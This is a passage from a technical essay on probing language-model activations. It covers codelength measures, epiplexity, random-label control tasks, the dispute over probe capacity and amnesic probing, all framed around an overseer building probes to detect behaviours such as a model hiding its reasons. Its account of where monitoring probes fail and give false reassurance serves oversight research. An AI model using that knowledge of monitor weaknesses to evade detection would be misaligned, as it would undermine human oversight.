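Suppose 800 yes-or-no labels are split into blocks of 100, 100, 200 and 400. The probe's loss on the last three blocks might be 0.5, 0.2 and 0.1 bits per label for an easy property, and 0.95, 0.8 and 0.5 for a hard one.

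| Labels in the block | Labels already used for training | Easy property (bits) | Hard property (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0 | 100 | 100 |
| 100 | 100 | 50 | 95 |
| 200 | 200 | 40 | 160 |
| 400 | 400 | 40 | 200 |
| Total | | 230 | 555 |

Sending the labels without a model takes 800 bits. Both properties take fewer bits with a model, so both are readable to some extent, but the easy one saves more than twice as many bits as the hard one.

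That comparison assumes that "yes" and "no" are about equally common. If only 5% of the labels were "yes", Alice could send all 800 in about 229 bits using only the base rate, which is as few bits as the easy property in the table needs. An overseer who studies a rare behaviour should therefore compare a codelength with that of a code that uses only the base rate.

Every loss in the table comes from labels the probe had not yet seen, so memorising old labels doesn't help. If each label had been a coin toss, the expected total would be at least 800 bits, and confident guesses by the probe would raise it further.

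Retraining the probe from scratch at every block can be slow. *Preliminary Insights in Chronos Frequency Data Understanding and Reconstruction* (2026), which applies the online code to a time-series model, instead updates a single probe as the data arrive and mixes in older examples so that the probe doesn't forget them.

### Separating the rule from the labels

The online code gives a single total length, but Voita and Titov also estimate how much of it describes the rule. They subtract the number of bits the labels would take if Bob had the final probe from the start. Suppose the final probe for the easy property has an average loss of 0.05 bits on the 800 labels it was trained on. Those labels would then take 40 bits, which leaves 190 of the 230 bits for the rule.

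This was a heuristic, since the bits Alice sends encode only labels, not weights. *Does Compression Imply Generalization?* (Yang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) proves a version of it. When training fits the labels almost perfectly, the expected difference is at least the number of bits needed to describe the trained weights, using a code suited to the weights that the training procedure tends to produce. A small linear probe doesn't fit noisy labels that closely, so the split is still a heuristic for many of the probes an overseer would use.

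The choice of which loss to subtract also matters. *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* (Donoway, Joren and colleagues, 2026) subtracts the final model's loss on fresh test data instead of its loss on the training labels. If a probe is large enough to memorise 800 coin tosses, its training loss ends near zero, so Voita and Titov's subtraction attributes at least 800 bits to the rule, nearly all of it memorised noise. On fresh data, a sensibly trained probe still loses about 1 bit per label, so Donoway and colleagues' subtraction gives roughly zero. Their version is the better guide to how much the probe has learned that will carry over to new cases. It can go negative if the probe has trained so long that its predictions on new data have become worse.

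### The ELMo experiments

Voita and Titov tested both codes on ELMo, a 2018 language model that is tiny by current standards. They used about 950,000 words of English text in which annotators had marked every word with one of 45 part-of-speech tags. The probe had two hidden layers of 1,000 units. They also ran the same probe on a control task that gave each distinct word a random tag, which stayed the same wherever the word appeared. Layer 0 of ELMo represents each word without its context, while layers 1 and 2 add context. In each pair below, the figure for real tags comes first.

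| Layer | Accuracy (%) | Variational code (kilobits) | Online code (kilobits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 93.7 / 96.3 | 163 / 267 | 173 / 302 |
| 1 | 97.5 / 91.9 | 85 / 470 | 96 / 515 |
| 2 | 97.3 / 89.4 | 103 / 612 | 115 / 717 |

On layer 1 the probe scores 97.5% on real tags and 91.9% on random ones, which could suggest that ELMo encodes the random tags almost as well. But the random tags take 470 kilobits to send and the real ones take 85. Per word, that is about 0.49 bits against 0.09. (The random tags still compress a lot compared with the 5 or so bits per word of an uncompressed code, because common words keep coming up with the same tag.)

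The extra bits went into a larger probe. Training pruned the probe for real tags on layer 1 to 664 of its 1,024 inputs, 55 units in the first hidden layer and 35 in the second, or about 40,000 weights. The probe for random tags on the same layer kept 824 inputs, 272 units in the first hidden layer and 260 in the second, or about 307,000 weights.

At layer 0, the probe predicts random tags more accurately than real ones. Voita and Titov say accuracy gives the wrong result here, but the result seems right. A word's identity fully determines its random tag but only partly determines its real one ("run" can be a noun or a verb), so a probe that sees only the word can predict the random tags more often. Codelength also counts how much the probe had to memorise to do this, which accuracy leaves out.

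The codelengths also depended less than accuracy on the choice of probe and random seed. Voita and Titov tried ten probe settings, with one or two hidden layers of 50 to 1,000 units. On layer 0, accuracy was higher for random tags in eight settings and for real tags in the other two. The variational codelength was always shorter for real tags, at 159 to 163 kilobits, than for random tags, at 254 to 336. Layer 1 had higher accuracy than layer 2 with one seed and lower accuracy with another, by fractions of a percentage point each time, but the two layers' codelengths were always well separated.

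In another test they replaced all of ELMo's weights above layer 0 with random matrices and compared the result with the trained model on seven tasks. The table gives variational codelengths in kilobits for two of those tasks.

| Task | Layer 0 | Untrained layer 1 | Trained layer 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech | 483 | 273 | 209 |
| Type of phrase | 1,181 | 877 | 603 |

The codes are shorter for the trained network, but the untrained one still achieves about three quarters of the trained network's saving over layer 0 for parts of speech and about half for phrase types. Its random matrices mix information from neighbouring words into each position, and a probe can use some of it. So even if activations compress a label better than the words do, an overseer can't conclude that training put the property there.

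It's also not obvious that codelength separates trained from untrained networks better than accuracy does. On parts of speech, the untrained network makes nearly twice as many errors as the trained one (95.7% accuracy against 97.8%), but its codelength is only 1.3 times as long. When the task was to decide whether two phrases refer to the same thing, the variational code was shorter for the untrained layer 2 (54.3 kilobits) than for the trained one (56.8), although both accuracy and the online code favoured the trained layer. The evidence for codelength is much stronger on the random tags.

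### Dependence on the size of the dataset

An online codelength is the area under a learning curve from the first label to the last, so it depends on how many labels are available. *Evaluating representations by the complexity of learning low-loss predictors* (Whitney, Song and colleagues, 2020) shows that more data can reverse a comparison between two representations.

Their example extends the previous section's exclusive-or to many bits. Each input is a string of $d$ random bits, and the label indicates whether an odd number of bits in a secret subset are 1. One representation is the raw string. The other is a single bit, the label flipped with probability $\alpha$. With $\alpha = 0.1$, the noisy bit helps predict the label immediately, but more examples don't improve the prediction, so each label always takes about 0.47 bits to encode. With the raw string, an observer who knows the form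 of the rule can solve for the secret subset by linear algebra. Each label takes a full bit to encode if the earlier examples don't determine it and no bits if they do. Exactly $d$ labels can be undetermined in this way, so the total levels off at $d$ bits, the number needed to specify the secret subset.

For $d=100$, the noisy bit gives the shorter code up to about 213 labels, and the raw string gives the shorter code after that. With 1,000 labels, the total code length is about 469 bits with the noisy bit and about 100 bits with the raw string.

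Whitney and colleagues found the same kind of reversal in ELMo. With 461 labelled words, the code for part-of-speech tags was 12% shorter on layer 0 than on layer 1, but with 474,838 words it was 43% shorter on layer 1. Somebody who will only ever have 461 labels may well be better off with layer 0, but it would be a mistake to treat that result as a fact about the layers, because it depends on the number of labels.

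To remove the dependence, Whitney and colleagues ask the user to choose a loss $\varepsilon$ that counts as good enough. They define the *surplus description length* as the total loss above that target,

$$\text{SDL}(\varepsilon) = \sum_{i=1}^{\infty}\max\left(0,\; L(i) - \varepsilon\right),$$

where $L(i)$ is the expected loss on new data of a probe trained on $i$ labels. A companion measure, the *sample complexity*, is the smallest number of labels for which $L(i)\le\varepsilon$. If the probe keeps improving, both stop changing once it has reached the target, however much more data arrive.

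In the 800-label example, with a target loss of 0.2 bits, the easy property reaches the target with 200 labels. Its surplus is 110 bits, 80 from the first block and 30 from the second. The hard property never reaches the target, so an overseer could report only that it needs more than 400 labels and has a surplus of at least 395 bits. For ELMo, with a target loss of 0.1, layer 1 needed about 238,000 labels and layer 2 about 475,000, while layer 0 didn't reach the target even with the whole dataset. With 461 labels, the method returned only lower bounds for all three layers, as it should when there is too little data to determine the values.

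Pimentel and Cotterell, whose Bayesian learner appeared in the previous section, point out that the surplus can itself grow without limit. If $\varepsilon$ is the lowest loss that any observer could reach, the surplus equals the information that the data provide about the learner's parameters, and determining a continuous parameter exactly takes infinitely many bits. The objection no longer applies when $\varepsilon$ is slightly above that minimum, where a practical overseer would set it anyway.

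### Accuracy against complexity

The variational code also depends on the prior $\alpha$. In *Pareto Probing*, Pimentel, Saphra and colleagues (2020) object that a researcher can always "hack" the prior to give a favoured probe a short code. The online code has no explicit prior, but the probe's architecture and training procedure act as one, because they determine which rules the probe finds quickly.

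Pimentel and colleagues prefer to keep accuracy and complexity separate rather than merge them into one number. They train many probes on each representation, plot accuracy against complexity, and keep the *Pareto frontier*, the probes that no other probe beats on both counts. Their measures of complexity include the size of a linear probe's weight matrix and the accuracy a probe can reach on training data with shuffled labels, which shows how much it can memorise. They compare whole frontiers by the area under each one, called the Pareto hypervolume.

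On part-of-speech tagging in Basque, Finnish and Turkish, probes on fastText, which gives each word a fixed vector regardless of context, were more accurate than probes on BERT at every level of complexity. Probes on vectors that only identified the word were too. The likely reason is that the task is too easy, since looking up each word's tag in a dictionary built from the training data gets 86% right in English. On the much harder task of parsing the grammatical structure of whole sentences, BERT's hypervolume in English was 0.57, against 0.40 for fastText.

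Pimentel and Cotterell later partly retracted the conclusion about easy tasks. They trained probes on anywhere from a single example to a full annotated corpus, and found that part-of-speech tagging was hard enough to distinguish between representations when labels were scarce. As the English data grew, probes on random word vectors slowly came close to the performance of probes on fastText vectors. Both kinds of vector identify the word, so they hold the same information about its tag. They differed mainly in how many examples a probe needed to use that information.

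For an overseer, the frontier has a practical advantage over a codelength because it doesn't fix how to weigh errors against complexity. A codelength measures both in bits and counts them equally, but a bit of probe weights may not matter as much to the overseer as a bit of prediction error.

### Epiplexity

All these measures depend on a particular probe or learner. Finzi and colleagues replace it with a limit on computing time. Their observer may use any program $P$ that, for data of $n$ bits, takes at most $T(n)$ steps to compute the probability of a given dataset, and at most $T(n)$ to draw a random sample from the same distribution. Let $\mathcal{P}_T$ be the set of these programs and $|P|$ the length of a program in bits. The best program for a random dataset $X$ gives the shortest total description:

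$$P^* = \underset{P\in\mathcal{P}_T}{\arg\min}\left\{|P| + \mathbb{E}\left[\log_2\frac{1}{P(X)}\right]\right\}.$$

Finzi and colleagues then split that description into

$$S_T(X) = |P^*| \qquad\text{and}\qquad H_T(X) = \mathbb{E}\left[\log_2\frac{1}{P^*(X)}\right].$$

The program's length, $S_T$, is the *epiplexity* (short for "epistemic complexity"). It measures the structure that an observer with this much time can learn. The rest, $H_T$, is the *time-bounded entropy*, which looks random to that observer whether or not it is. A conditional version, $S_T(Y|X)$ and $H_T(Y|X)$, applies to predicting labels from activations. It has the same two parts as the variational code, with a program in place of the weights.

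A pseudorandom generator stretches a short random seed into a long string that no polynomial-time test can distinguish from coin tosses. If the seed has 256 bits and the string has a million, the string's ordinary entropy is at most 256 bits. But Finzi and colleagues prove that for polynomial-time observers, the string's time-bounded entropy is nearly its full length, while its epiplexity, the amount of structure such observers can learn from it, is close to a small constant.

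The main worked case uses cellular automata. Each starts from a row of 64 random cells, each 0 or 1, and a fixed rule updates every cell according to its own value and those of its two neighbours. A transformer has to predict the row after 48 updates from the first row. The first row determines the last, so the conditional entropy is zero for every rule, but the measurements differed greatly between rules.

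| Rule | Time-bounded entropy | Epiplexity | Loss during training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | Low | Low | Falls quickly, then flat |
| 30 | High | Low | Hardly moves |
| 54 | Medium | High | Keeps falling slowly |

Rule 15 sets each cell to the opposite of its left neighbour. After 48 updates the flips cancel out and the row has moved 48 places, which is easy for a transformer to learn. Rule 30 scrambles the row so thoroughly that the transformer learns no pattern. Rule 54 produces moving shapes that collide in regular ways, and a transformer can keep learning more about them.

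Finzi and colleagues estimate epiplexity in two ways. The first takes the area under the training curve above its final loss, much as Voita and Titov do to estimate the rule's description length. The second, which is more rigorous, trains a "student" model on data that a "teacher" model generates and adds up the gap between their predictions at each step. The first estimate is usually several times larger, but the two mostly rank datasets in the same order.

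Both methods search only among neural networks, so their estimates can be far from the values given by the definition. An ordinary program can run rule 30 for 48 steps with about 3,000 cell updates, far less computation than training a transformer takes. If the search included that program, both the epiplexity and the time-bounded entropy would be close to zero. The final row was random only for a network that had to predict it directly. Finzi and colleagues saw a similar change with rule 54 when they trained a second model to write out the intermediate rows. Beyond a certain amount of computation, the second model suddenly overtook the first, and the measured epiplexity dropped sharply because the extra computation had made a simpler rule learnable.

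For their main result on ordinary data, Finzi and colleagues compared text, chess games and small images using the same amount of computation. Text had the most epiplexity and images the least, even though the images held the most information overall. More than 99% of that information was unpredictable detail such as exact pixel values. They suggest that text's high epiplexity is why training on it transfers so widely to other tasks.

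A chess experiment tests the link to transfer more directly. They trained models on the same games in two formats, with the final position either after the moves or before them. Putting the position first forces the model to work backwards to the moves, and this format had higher epiplexity. After further training, the two models did about equally well on chess puzzles, but the position-first model was clearly better at judging who was ahead. The result fits their account but doesn't show that it holds in general, because epiplexity doesn't measure whether the structure is relevant to a given task.

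Like V-information, epiplexity doesn't count the computation needed to find the best program. For the previous section's encrypted messages, that program contains the private key. Epiplexity does count the key's length, but a key is only a few thousand bits long. With a million labelled messages, the shortest description would include the key, and the topic would count as learnable structure. The online code handles this case better because it uses a real training procedure, which would fail to find the key. Alice would therefore still need the full number of bits to send each label.

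### What detection will cost

When probes for two behaviours eventually reach the same AUROC, the block-by-block losses behind an online codelength show how many confirmed cases each probe needed. The pruned network from a variational code shows how large a probe the overseer will have to run. On ELMo's layer 1, the pruned probe for random tags had nearly eight times as many weights as the one for real tags, and a monitor that reads every token must use those weights for each token.

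Wu and Wei (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Safety Probes*, provide current figures for labels. They trained probes on 20 language models with between 32 and a million labels, for six tasks such as spotting false statements and harmful requests. They measure error as 1 minus AUROC instead of in bits, but their learning curves answer much the same need. For the task of telling true statements from false ones, the error starts at 0.5 and falls towards a floor. With $D$ labels, a probe covers roughly the fraction

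$$\frac{D}{D + D_0}$$

of that distance, so $D_0$ is the number of labels that takes it halfway.

In the Qwen2.5 family, $D_0$ falls from 8,200 labels for the 0.5-billion-parameter model to 240 for the 72-billion-parameter one, and the floor falls from about 0.18 to 0.06. A monitor trained on $D_0$ labels is only halfway to the floor and still performs poorly, with an AUROC of about 0.72 on the largest model. Covering 90% of the distance takes nine times $D_0$, or around 2,200 labels on the largest model and 74,000 on the smallest. These results suggest that larger models are easier to read, at least for an overseer that can run them.

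The best probe also depends on how many labels are available. These figures are for a probe that reads all layers at every token, which has 100,352 weights on a model with 7 billion parameters. Wu and Wei also tried a linear probe that reads one layer at the last token and has 3,584 weights. The small probe approached its floor with fewer labels in every model family, but in the Qwen2.5 family the large one overtook it when labels were plentiful. An overseer who chose a probe based on a small pilot study could easily choose the wrong one, as in Whitney and colleagues' example.

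With fifty confirmed cases and the larger probe, the formula gives an AUROC of about 0.58 even on the 72-billion-parameter model. The small probe should do somewhat better. But all six tasks concern the content of text the model has read, such as whether a claim is false or a request is harmful, and Wu and Wei could produce up to a million labelled examples for each. Nobody has a comparable supply of confirmed cases in which a model hid its reasons, and detecting that could take many more labels.

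## Random-label tests and the dispute over probe capacity

A probe trained on a language model can score highly because the model has learned the property, or because the probe is powerful enough to learn the task from its training labels. Researchers often take a high score as a sign of the first. To find out how much a probe can learn by itself, Hewitt and Liang (2019) trained probes on random labels, which no language model could have learned, in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*.

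### How a control task works

Their main example is the random tagging task that Voita and Titov later reused. This *control task* randomly assigns each distinct word one of 45 part-of-speech tags, which stays the same wherever the word appears. If "run" gets the adverb tag, every "run" in the training and test sentences is labeled an adverb, whatever its real part of speech. The task samples tags at their real frequencies, so its mix of labels is similar to that of real part-of-speech tagging.

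Grammar and context don't help a probe predict a random tag. The probe has to identify the word from the activations and memorise the tag that word had in training, so its accuracy on words absent from the training data is no better than guessing. Hewitt and Liang define *selectivity* as the probe's accuracy on the real tags minus its accuracy on the random ones.

Each word gets one random tag and keeps it wherever it occurs, so a probe that memorises the tags in training also does better on the test set. The control score therefore measures how much the probe can memorise. If every occurrence had its own random tag, a probe could memorise the whole training set and still do no better than chance on new sentences, so even the most powerful probe would look selective.

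Hewitt and Liang built a second control task, this one for probes that identify which word each word in a sentence depends on grammatically. (In "dogs chase cats", both nouns depend on "chase".) They randomly assigned each distinct word one of three rules: always point to itself, to the first word of the sentence or to the last.

### The scores

These are accuracies in per cent for probes on the first contextual layer of ELMo, the 2018 language model from the previous section.

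| Probe | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| Linear, limited to rank 10 | 97.0 | 64.0 | 33.0 |
| One hidden layer, 1,000 units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| The same, with dropout | 97.5 | 93.4 | 4.1 |
| One hidden layer, 10 units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

Replacing the linear probe with one that has a hidden layer of 1,000 units raises accuracy by 0.1 points on the real tags and 21.6 points on the random ones. Hewitt and Liang suggest that the small gain on real tags may come from the probe's greater capacity. On dependencies, the probe with one hidden layer did better on the random task (93.0%) than on the real one (92.3%).

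A high control score shows that a probe can memorise random labels, but not that it memorised to get its score on the real tags. In Voita and Titov's experiments, a probe on ELMo's context-free layer reached 93.7% on the real tags, so a probe that reaches 97% is very likely using context as well as the word itself.

The probes also made different mistakes. In company names such as "Environmental Systems Co.", the multilayer probe often tagged "Systems" as a plural proper noun, though the annotators had marked it as singular. The linear probe made this mistake much less often. Hewitt and Liang guess that the stronger probe picked up signs of a plural and signs of a name separately and combined them itself. If so, the probe's output included a distinction that was not in ELMo's representations.

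### Limiting the probe

Shrinking the hidden layer from 1,000 units to 10 worked well, cutting the score on random tags by 12 points and the score on real tags by only 0.1. Training on fewer sentences also helped with tags, since the real rules take fewer examples to learn than an arbitrary list, but it badly hurt accuracy on dependencies. *Weight decay*, a penalty on large weights, was especially useful for dependencies. It raised the one-hidden-layer probe's selectivity from −0.7 to 6.2, but accuracy on the real task fell from 92.3% to 90.5%.

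*Dropout*, which switches off random parts of the probe during training, was the most popular method at the time, but it made the multilayer tagging probes slightly less selective. Stopping training early made little difference for tagging. However, early stopping made multilayer dependency probes more selective, and dropout greatly helped the simplest dependency probe. People mostly use these methods to narrow the gap between training and test scores. A memorised list of words and tags also works on the test sentences, so narrowing that gap need not prevent memorisation.

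The number of weights is a poor guide to capacity. ELMo's activations have 1,024 numbers, so the rank-10 linear probe and the ten-unit multilayer probe each have about 10,700 weights (leaving out bias terms). They differ only in the nonlinear stage, yet the linear probe gets 64.0% of the random tags right and the multilayer probe gets 80.6%. The ten-unit probe also memorises more than the full linear probe, which has over four times as many weights.

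Control scores also depend on the activations. A linear probe on ELMo's second contextual layer gets 96.6% on real tags, compared with 97.2% for the first layer, but its selectivity is higher, at 31.4. The probe is the same for both layers, so the difference in selectivity probably arises because words are harder to recognise from the second. Hewitt and Liang therefore suggested that the first layer's higher accuracy might come from word identity rather than a better encoding of grammar. Hewitt and colleagues later checked this with conditional probing, which gives the word to both probes. For coarse part-of-speech tags, the first layer's advantage shrank from 0.04 bits to 0.02, so word identity seems to explain about half of it.

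### The case for the most powerful probe

Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, argued that researchers should always use the best probe they can train, however complex it is. They treat probing as a way to estimate the mutual information $I(T;R)$ between a label $T$ and the activations $R$. A probe's cross-entropy gives a lower bound on that quantity, and a better probe gives a tighter bound. On this view, Hewitt and Liang's worry that the probe has "just learned the task" rests on a false distinction, because learning to predict the label from the activations is the same as finding the information in them.

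Their other argument starts from the data processing inequality, which implies that the activations can't hold more information about the label than the sentence $S$ does. Pimentel and colleagues then assume that no two sentences produce the same activations. This is a mild assumption, since there are only countably many sentences and the vectors come from a continuous space (if we ignore rounding). Somebody with unlimited computing power could then work back from the activations to the sentence, so the inequality also holds in the other direction, and

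$$I(T;R) = I(T;S).$$

The same would be true of any network that keeps sentences distinct, even one with random weights. Pimentel and colleagues conclude that searching a model's activations for syntax is "nonsensical" under this definition, because the answer is known before anyone trains a probe.

### Control functions

Pimentel and colleagues agree that a probe's score needs a baseline. Hewitt and Liang's baseline changes the labels, while theirs changes the activations. A *control function* $c$ throws away part of the activation, and the *gain* is the information lost:

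$$\mathcal{G} = I(T;R) - I(T;c(R)) = I(T;R\,|\,c(R)).$$

Their control functions keep only the word's identity, for example by replacing the word's activation with its fixed fastText vector. The gain then measures what context adds. With perfect probes, it would equal the information the rest of the sentence gives about the label once the word is known, which depends only on the language, not on the model.

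They estimated the gain for a multilingual version of BERT in eleven languages, training 50 probes for each estimate and keeping the best. In English, a part-of-speech tag has 3.61 bits of entropy. A probe on BERT left 0.23 bits of uncertainty and a probe on fastText left 0.39, for a gain of 0.16 bits. The estimated gain was negative in six of the languages and lowest in Turkish, at −0.13 bits.

A true gain can't be negative, because BERT's activations determine the word. Pimentel and colleagues explain that the probes had too little training data to find all the information in the vectors. Their experiment therefore measured how easily a probe could learn from each kind of vector, even though their theory leaves that out.

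### Whether memorising is a fault

Pimentel and colleagues also ask why a researcher should penalise memorisation at all, since much of knowing a language is memory, as with vocabulary. Control tasks also remove the ambiguity found in normal language. The word "love" can be a noun or a verb, but a control task gives it only one random tag.

They add that the best possible method for a control task is a lookup table with no trained weights. It gives each word the tag it had in the training data and gives new words the most common tag. If 3% of the test words are new and the most common tag is correct for 13% of them, the table scores $1 - 0.03\times0.87$, or 97.4%. Choosing probes for high selectivity therefore means choosing probes that do badly on a task the table does almost perfectly.

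This is a good objection to ranking probes by selectivity alone, but it is weaker when the score is used as a warning. Suppose an overseer trains a probe to detect fraud, using transcripts about 50 companies. The probe could do well by remembering which companies were fraudulent, and the overseer would want to know that before using it on a new company.

### Ease of extraction

The main reply is that researchers want to know how easy a property is to extract, which mutual information doesn't measure. Pimentel and colleagues acknowledged this reading of Hewitt and Liang's work. They said that ease of extraction was hard to define and that no one had tried to define it, with the possible exception of Xu and colleagues' work on usable information. They urged other researchers to work on the problem.

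Hewitt and colleagues took up the point a year later. If we give every distinct sentence its own whole number, that number has exactly as much mutual information with any property of the sentence as BERT's activations do, but it is far less useful. Pimentel and colleagues had concluded from such results that probing was not well founded. Hewitt and colleagues instead conclude that probing was never meant to estimate mutual information.

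Pimentel and Cotterell, who helped make the 2020 argument, largely conceded this in 2021. They wrote that the earlier analysis had not accounted for the amount of data, and that with unlimited data and computation nobody would need a pretrained model. The data processing inequality doesn't hold for the Bayesian measure they proposed instead, so a model's layers can add information for a learner with few examples.

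Choosing probes by simplicity alone works no better. Pimentel and colleagues show in *Pareto Probing* that a vector that only identifies the word beats BERT when only the simplest probes count, because a very simple probe can use little besides the word's identity. Judging probes by accuracy alone turns probing into the ordinary task of building the best possible tagger.

The data-processing argument correctly shows that the total amount of information can't distinguish a useful layer from a useless one. But it gives no reason to use an unlimited probe when the aim is to learn what a limited one can read.

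### Comparing the two criteria

Zhu and Rudzicz (2020), in *An information theoretic view on selecting linguistic probes*, tried to settle the dispute mathematically. They write the expected loss of a probe $q$ as

$$H_q(T|R) = H(T) - I(T;R) + \mathbb{E}\left[\text{KL}(p\,\|\,q)\right],$$

where $p$ is the true distribution, and point out that the loss can be low because the activations hold a lot of information or because the probe fits the data well. They take this as support for Hewitt and Liang's distinction. It does show that a loss can't be used by itself to compare layers. A loss of 0.4 bits could come from a perfect probe on activations that leave 0.4 bits of uncertainty, or from a mediocre probe on activations that leave only 0.1. But a good fit can't push the expected loss below what the activations allow, so the equation gives no support to the idea that a strong probe reports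 information that isn't there.

Zhu and Rudzicz's main result is that the two selection criteria are nearly equivalent. If both sides measure performance by cross-entropy, each criterion subtracts the loss on the real task from the loss on a control, and the errors of the two estimates differ only by terms that don't matter for choosing a probe.

Their proof assumes that the random labels are independent of the activations. Hewitt and Liang's labels depend on the activations, because the activations encode the word and the word determines the tag. If the labels were independent, no probe could have reached 92.8% accuracy. The proof therefore covers an idealised control task, and the case for Hewitt and Liang's task depends on experiments.

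Zhu and Rudzicz ranked more than 10,000 probe settings by selectivity and by gain, using part-of-speech tags in three languages. The rank correlation between the two criteria was 0.16 in English, 0.09 in French and 0.14 in Spanish, where 1 would mean identical rankings and 0 no relationship. They call this high agreement because it is similar to the correlation between the accuracy and cross-entropy versions of a single criterion, which ranged from 0.06 to 0.18. But all of these correlations are low, so either switch reorders the probes a great deal. The two criteria agree more on practical advice, since smaller probes and a little weight decay usually helped under both.

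### A probe that runs through the model

Li, Cotterell and Sachan (2022), in *Probing via Prompting*, found a case in which two standard checks give conflicting results. Their probe has GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, produce the label itself. The input is 200 trainable vectors that act as an instruction, followed by the sentence and then the word in question. GPT-2's weights stay fixed. They compared this method with ordinary probes on the trained GPT-2 and on a copy with random weights.

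| Probe | Real tags, trained model | Random tags, trained model | Real tags, untrained model | Random tags, untrained model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 94.3 | 74.5 | 13.1 | 7.7 |
| Multilayer | 94.0 | 69.6 | 47.9 | 45.7 |
| Linear | 89.6 | 48.8 | 38.8 | 35.8 |

Prompting has the lowest selectivity of the three methods on the trained model, which suggests that it does the most learning of its own. But on the untrained model it barely beats always guessing the most common tag, which scores 12.6% on real tags and 6.6% on random ones. That result suggests that prompting does the least learning of its own. Li and colleagues conclude that a control score can't measure the probe alone, since prompting's control score is 74.5% with one set of weights and 7.7% with another.

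That conclusion seems right, but it is less clear that prompting learns little. GPT-2 can't have known the random tags beforehand, so the trainable vectors must have learned them while GPT-2 recognised the words, which an untrained network can't do. Similarly, when an overseer prompts the monitored model to report on itself, the model's own computing power becomes part of the probe's capacity.

### Three meanings of "the model has the property"

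Belinkov (2021), in *Probing Classifiers*, a review of the method, notes that researchers have described good probe scores as evidence of "quality", "readability" or "usability", often without defining the terms. Much of the dispute comes from running together three claims about a property:

- **The information is present.** Some function of the activations, however complicated, predicts the property.
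- **The information is easy to read.** A limited probe can learn to predict the property from a reasonable number of labels.
- **The model uses the information.** The model's behaviour would change if the information were missing.

The data-processing argument is about whether a property is present in the representation. Hewitt and Liang are mostly concerned with how easily it can be read, though selectivity measures this only indirectly, by showing how much a probe could have memorised. The codelengths in the previous section measure it more directly. Neither argument establishes whether the model uses the property, since a property can be present and easy to read without being used.

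Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020), in *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, trained small networks to judge whether one sentence follows from another, using only sentences in the past tense. Tense couldn't help with this task because it never varied. A probe could still tell past from present in the simplest network's activations 82.2% of the time, compared with 82.4% for a network trained on the same amount of ordinary data. The probe's training and test sentences had different verbs, so it couldn't have done this by memorising words. Most of the information seems to have come from the networks' pretrained word vectors. In a related test with random starting vectors, the probe's accuracy fell to about 60%, compared with 50% for guessing.

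Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, directly tested whether BERT uses a property by deleting that property from its final layer. They trained a linear probe, removed the directions it relied on, and repeated this until no linear probe could predict the property. Then they measured how well BERT still predicted words.

| Property removed | Probe accuracy before removal | Word prediction before | Word prediction after | After removing random directions |
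|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coarse part of speech | 92.3 | 94.1 | 61.9 | 89.7 |
| Names of people, places etc. | 93.5 | 94.0 | 83.1 | 92.6 |
| Start of a phrase | 85.1 | 94.0 | 94.2 | 93.8 |

A probe can find the start of a phrase with 85% accuracy, but deleting that information does not harm word prediction. Elazar and colleagues suggest that BERT may use the information in an earlier layer. The method also removes only what a linear probe can find, so a nonlinear copy could survive. Across the six properties they tested, probe accuracy had almost no correlation with the effect of removal, although six properties are too few to draw strong conclusions about the general relationship.

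*Representation in large language models* (2025) discusses a criterion by the philosopher Harding under which a system represents a property only if it uses information about that property to perform its task. By that standard, a probe's score alone can't establish that a model represents a property, whatever the probe's capacity.

### Choosing a probe for detection

An overseer who wants to explain a model's behaviour needs evidence that the model uses the information a probe finds. A selective probe can't provide this alone, so an intervention such as Elazar and colleagues' has to follow. Detection requires less evidence, since a safety filter doesn't have to explain the mechanism.

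For detection, then, Pimentel and colleagues are mostly right to recommend the best-performing probe, but "best" has to mean best with the labels and computing time the overseer has. The negative gains in Turkish illustrate this.

Hewitt and Liang's advice matters for detection when future cases may differ from the training data. Testing on ordinary held-out examples reveals the simplest failures. In *Steerable but Not Decodable* (2026), 591 of 1,272 probes fitted their training data almost perfectly, but 426 of those 591 failed on the test data. Such testing can't reveal a shortcut that works equally well on both sets, as memorised words do. An overseer can remove some shortcuts by splitting the data differently, as Mirtaheri and Belkin did when they kept all responses to a question on the same side of the split.

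To test for the remaining shortcuts, the overseer needs control tasks designed around them. Belinkov notes that the original control task suits properties of single words and that it is less clear how to apply it to whole sentences. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) adapts it to position in the chain of thought. Its probes predict whether an activation taken from a chain of thought will help the model recover the answer. Activations from earlier positions help more often, so a probe could do well just by recognising the position. One control therefore shuffles the labels among activations at the same position. All 50 probes beat this control, by an average of 0.28 in AUROC on Llama 3.1 8B and 0.26 on Qwen 2.5 7B.

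A control can give false reassurance if it tests for the wrong shortcut. *Refit the Probe* (2026) tests probes on small networks that track, among other things, whether a running count is odd or even. The probes score at least 99.97% on the real labels and about 50% on a control that swaps whole sequences of labels between inputs. This result rules out the possibility that position alone predicts the labels. It shows little about the probe's capacity, because even a probe that had memorized every training sequence would score about 50% on new ones.

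*Excess Separability* (2026) adds a second control to random labels. It uses probes to look for signs that a model saw a benchmark's questions during training, by comparing those questions with another set. The two sets may also differ in wording or style, so the method requires comparing the probe with the strongest classifier that anyone can build from those surface differences. An overseer can run the same control on a deception probe. If a classifier that sees only the text does just as well, the overseer can use it instead of the activations.

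## Perfect matches between algorithms and untrained networks

Elazar and colleagues tested whether BERT uses a property by deleting it. A more demanding test is to change the property's value. If an overseer thinks a model computes an intermediate result, they can overwrite that result inside the network and check whether the model's answer changes accordingly. Such interventions seem to resolve the doubts about probes, because they test whether the network uses the information.

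*Causal abstraction* is the theory behind these tests. An algorithm is a causal abstraction of a network if changing a variable in the algorithm has the same effect on the answer as changing the matching part of the network. Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2025) use the theory as a common framework for many ways of studying networks, including deletion experiments and steering, which pushes activations in a chosen direction.

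### Swapping one variable

Suppose the task is to take four bits and answer "yes" if the bits match within both the first pair and the second pair, or within neither. One algorithm sets $d_1$ to 1 if the first two bits differ and to 0 if they match, sets $d_2$ the same way for the last two, and answers "yes" if $d_1 = d_2$.

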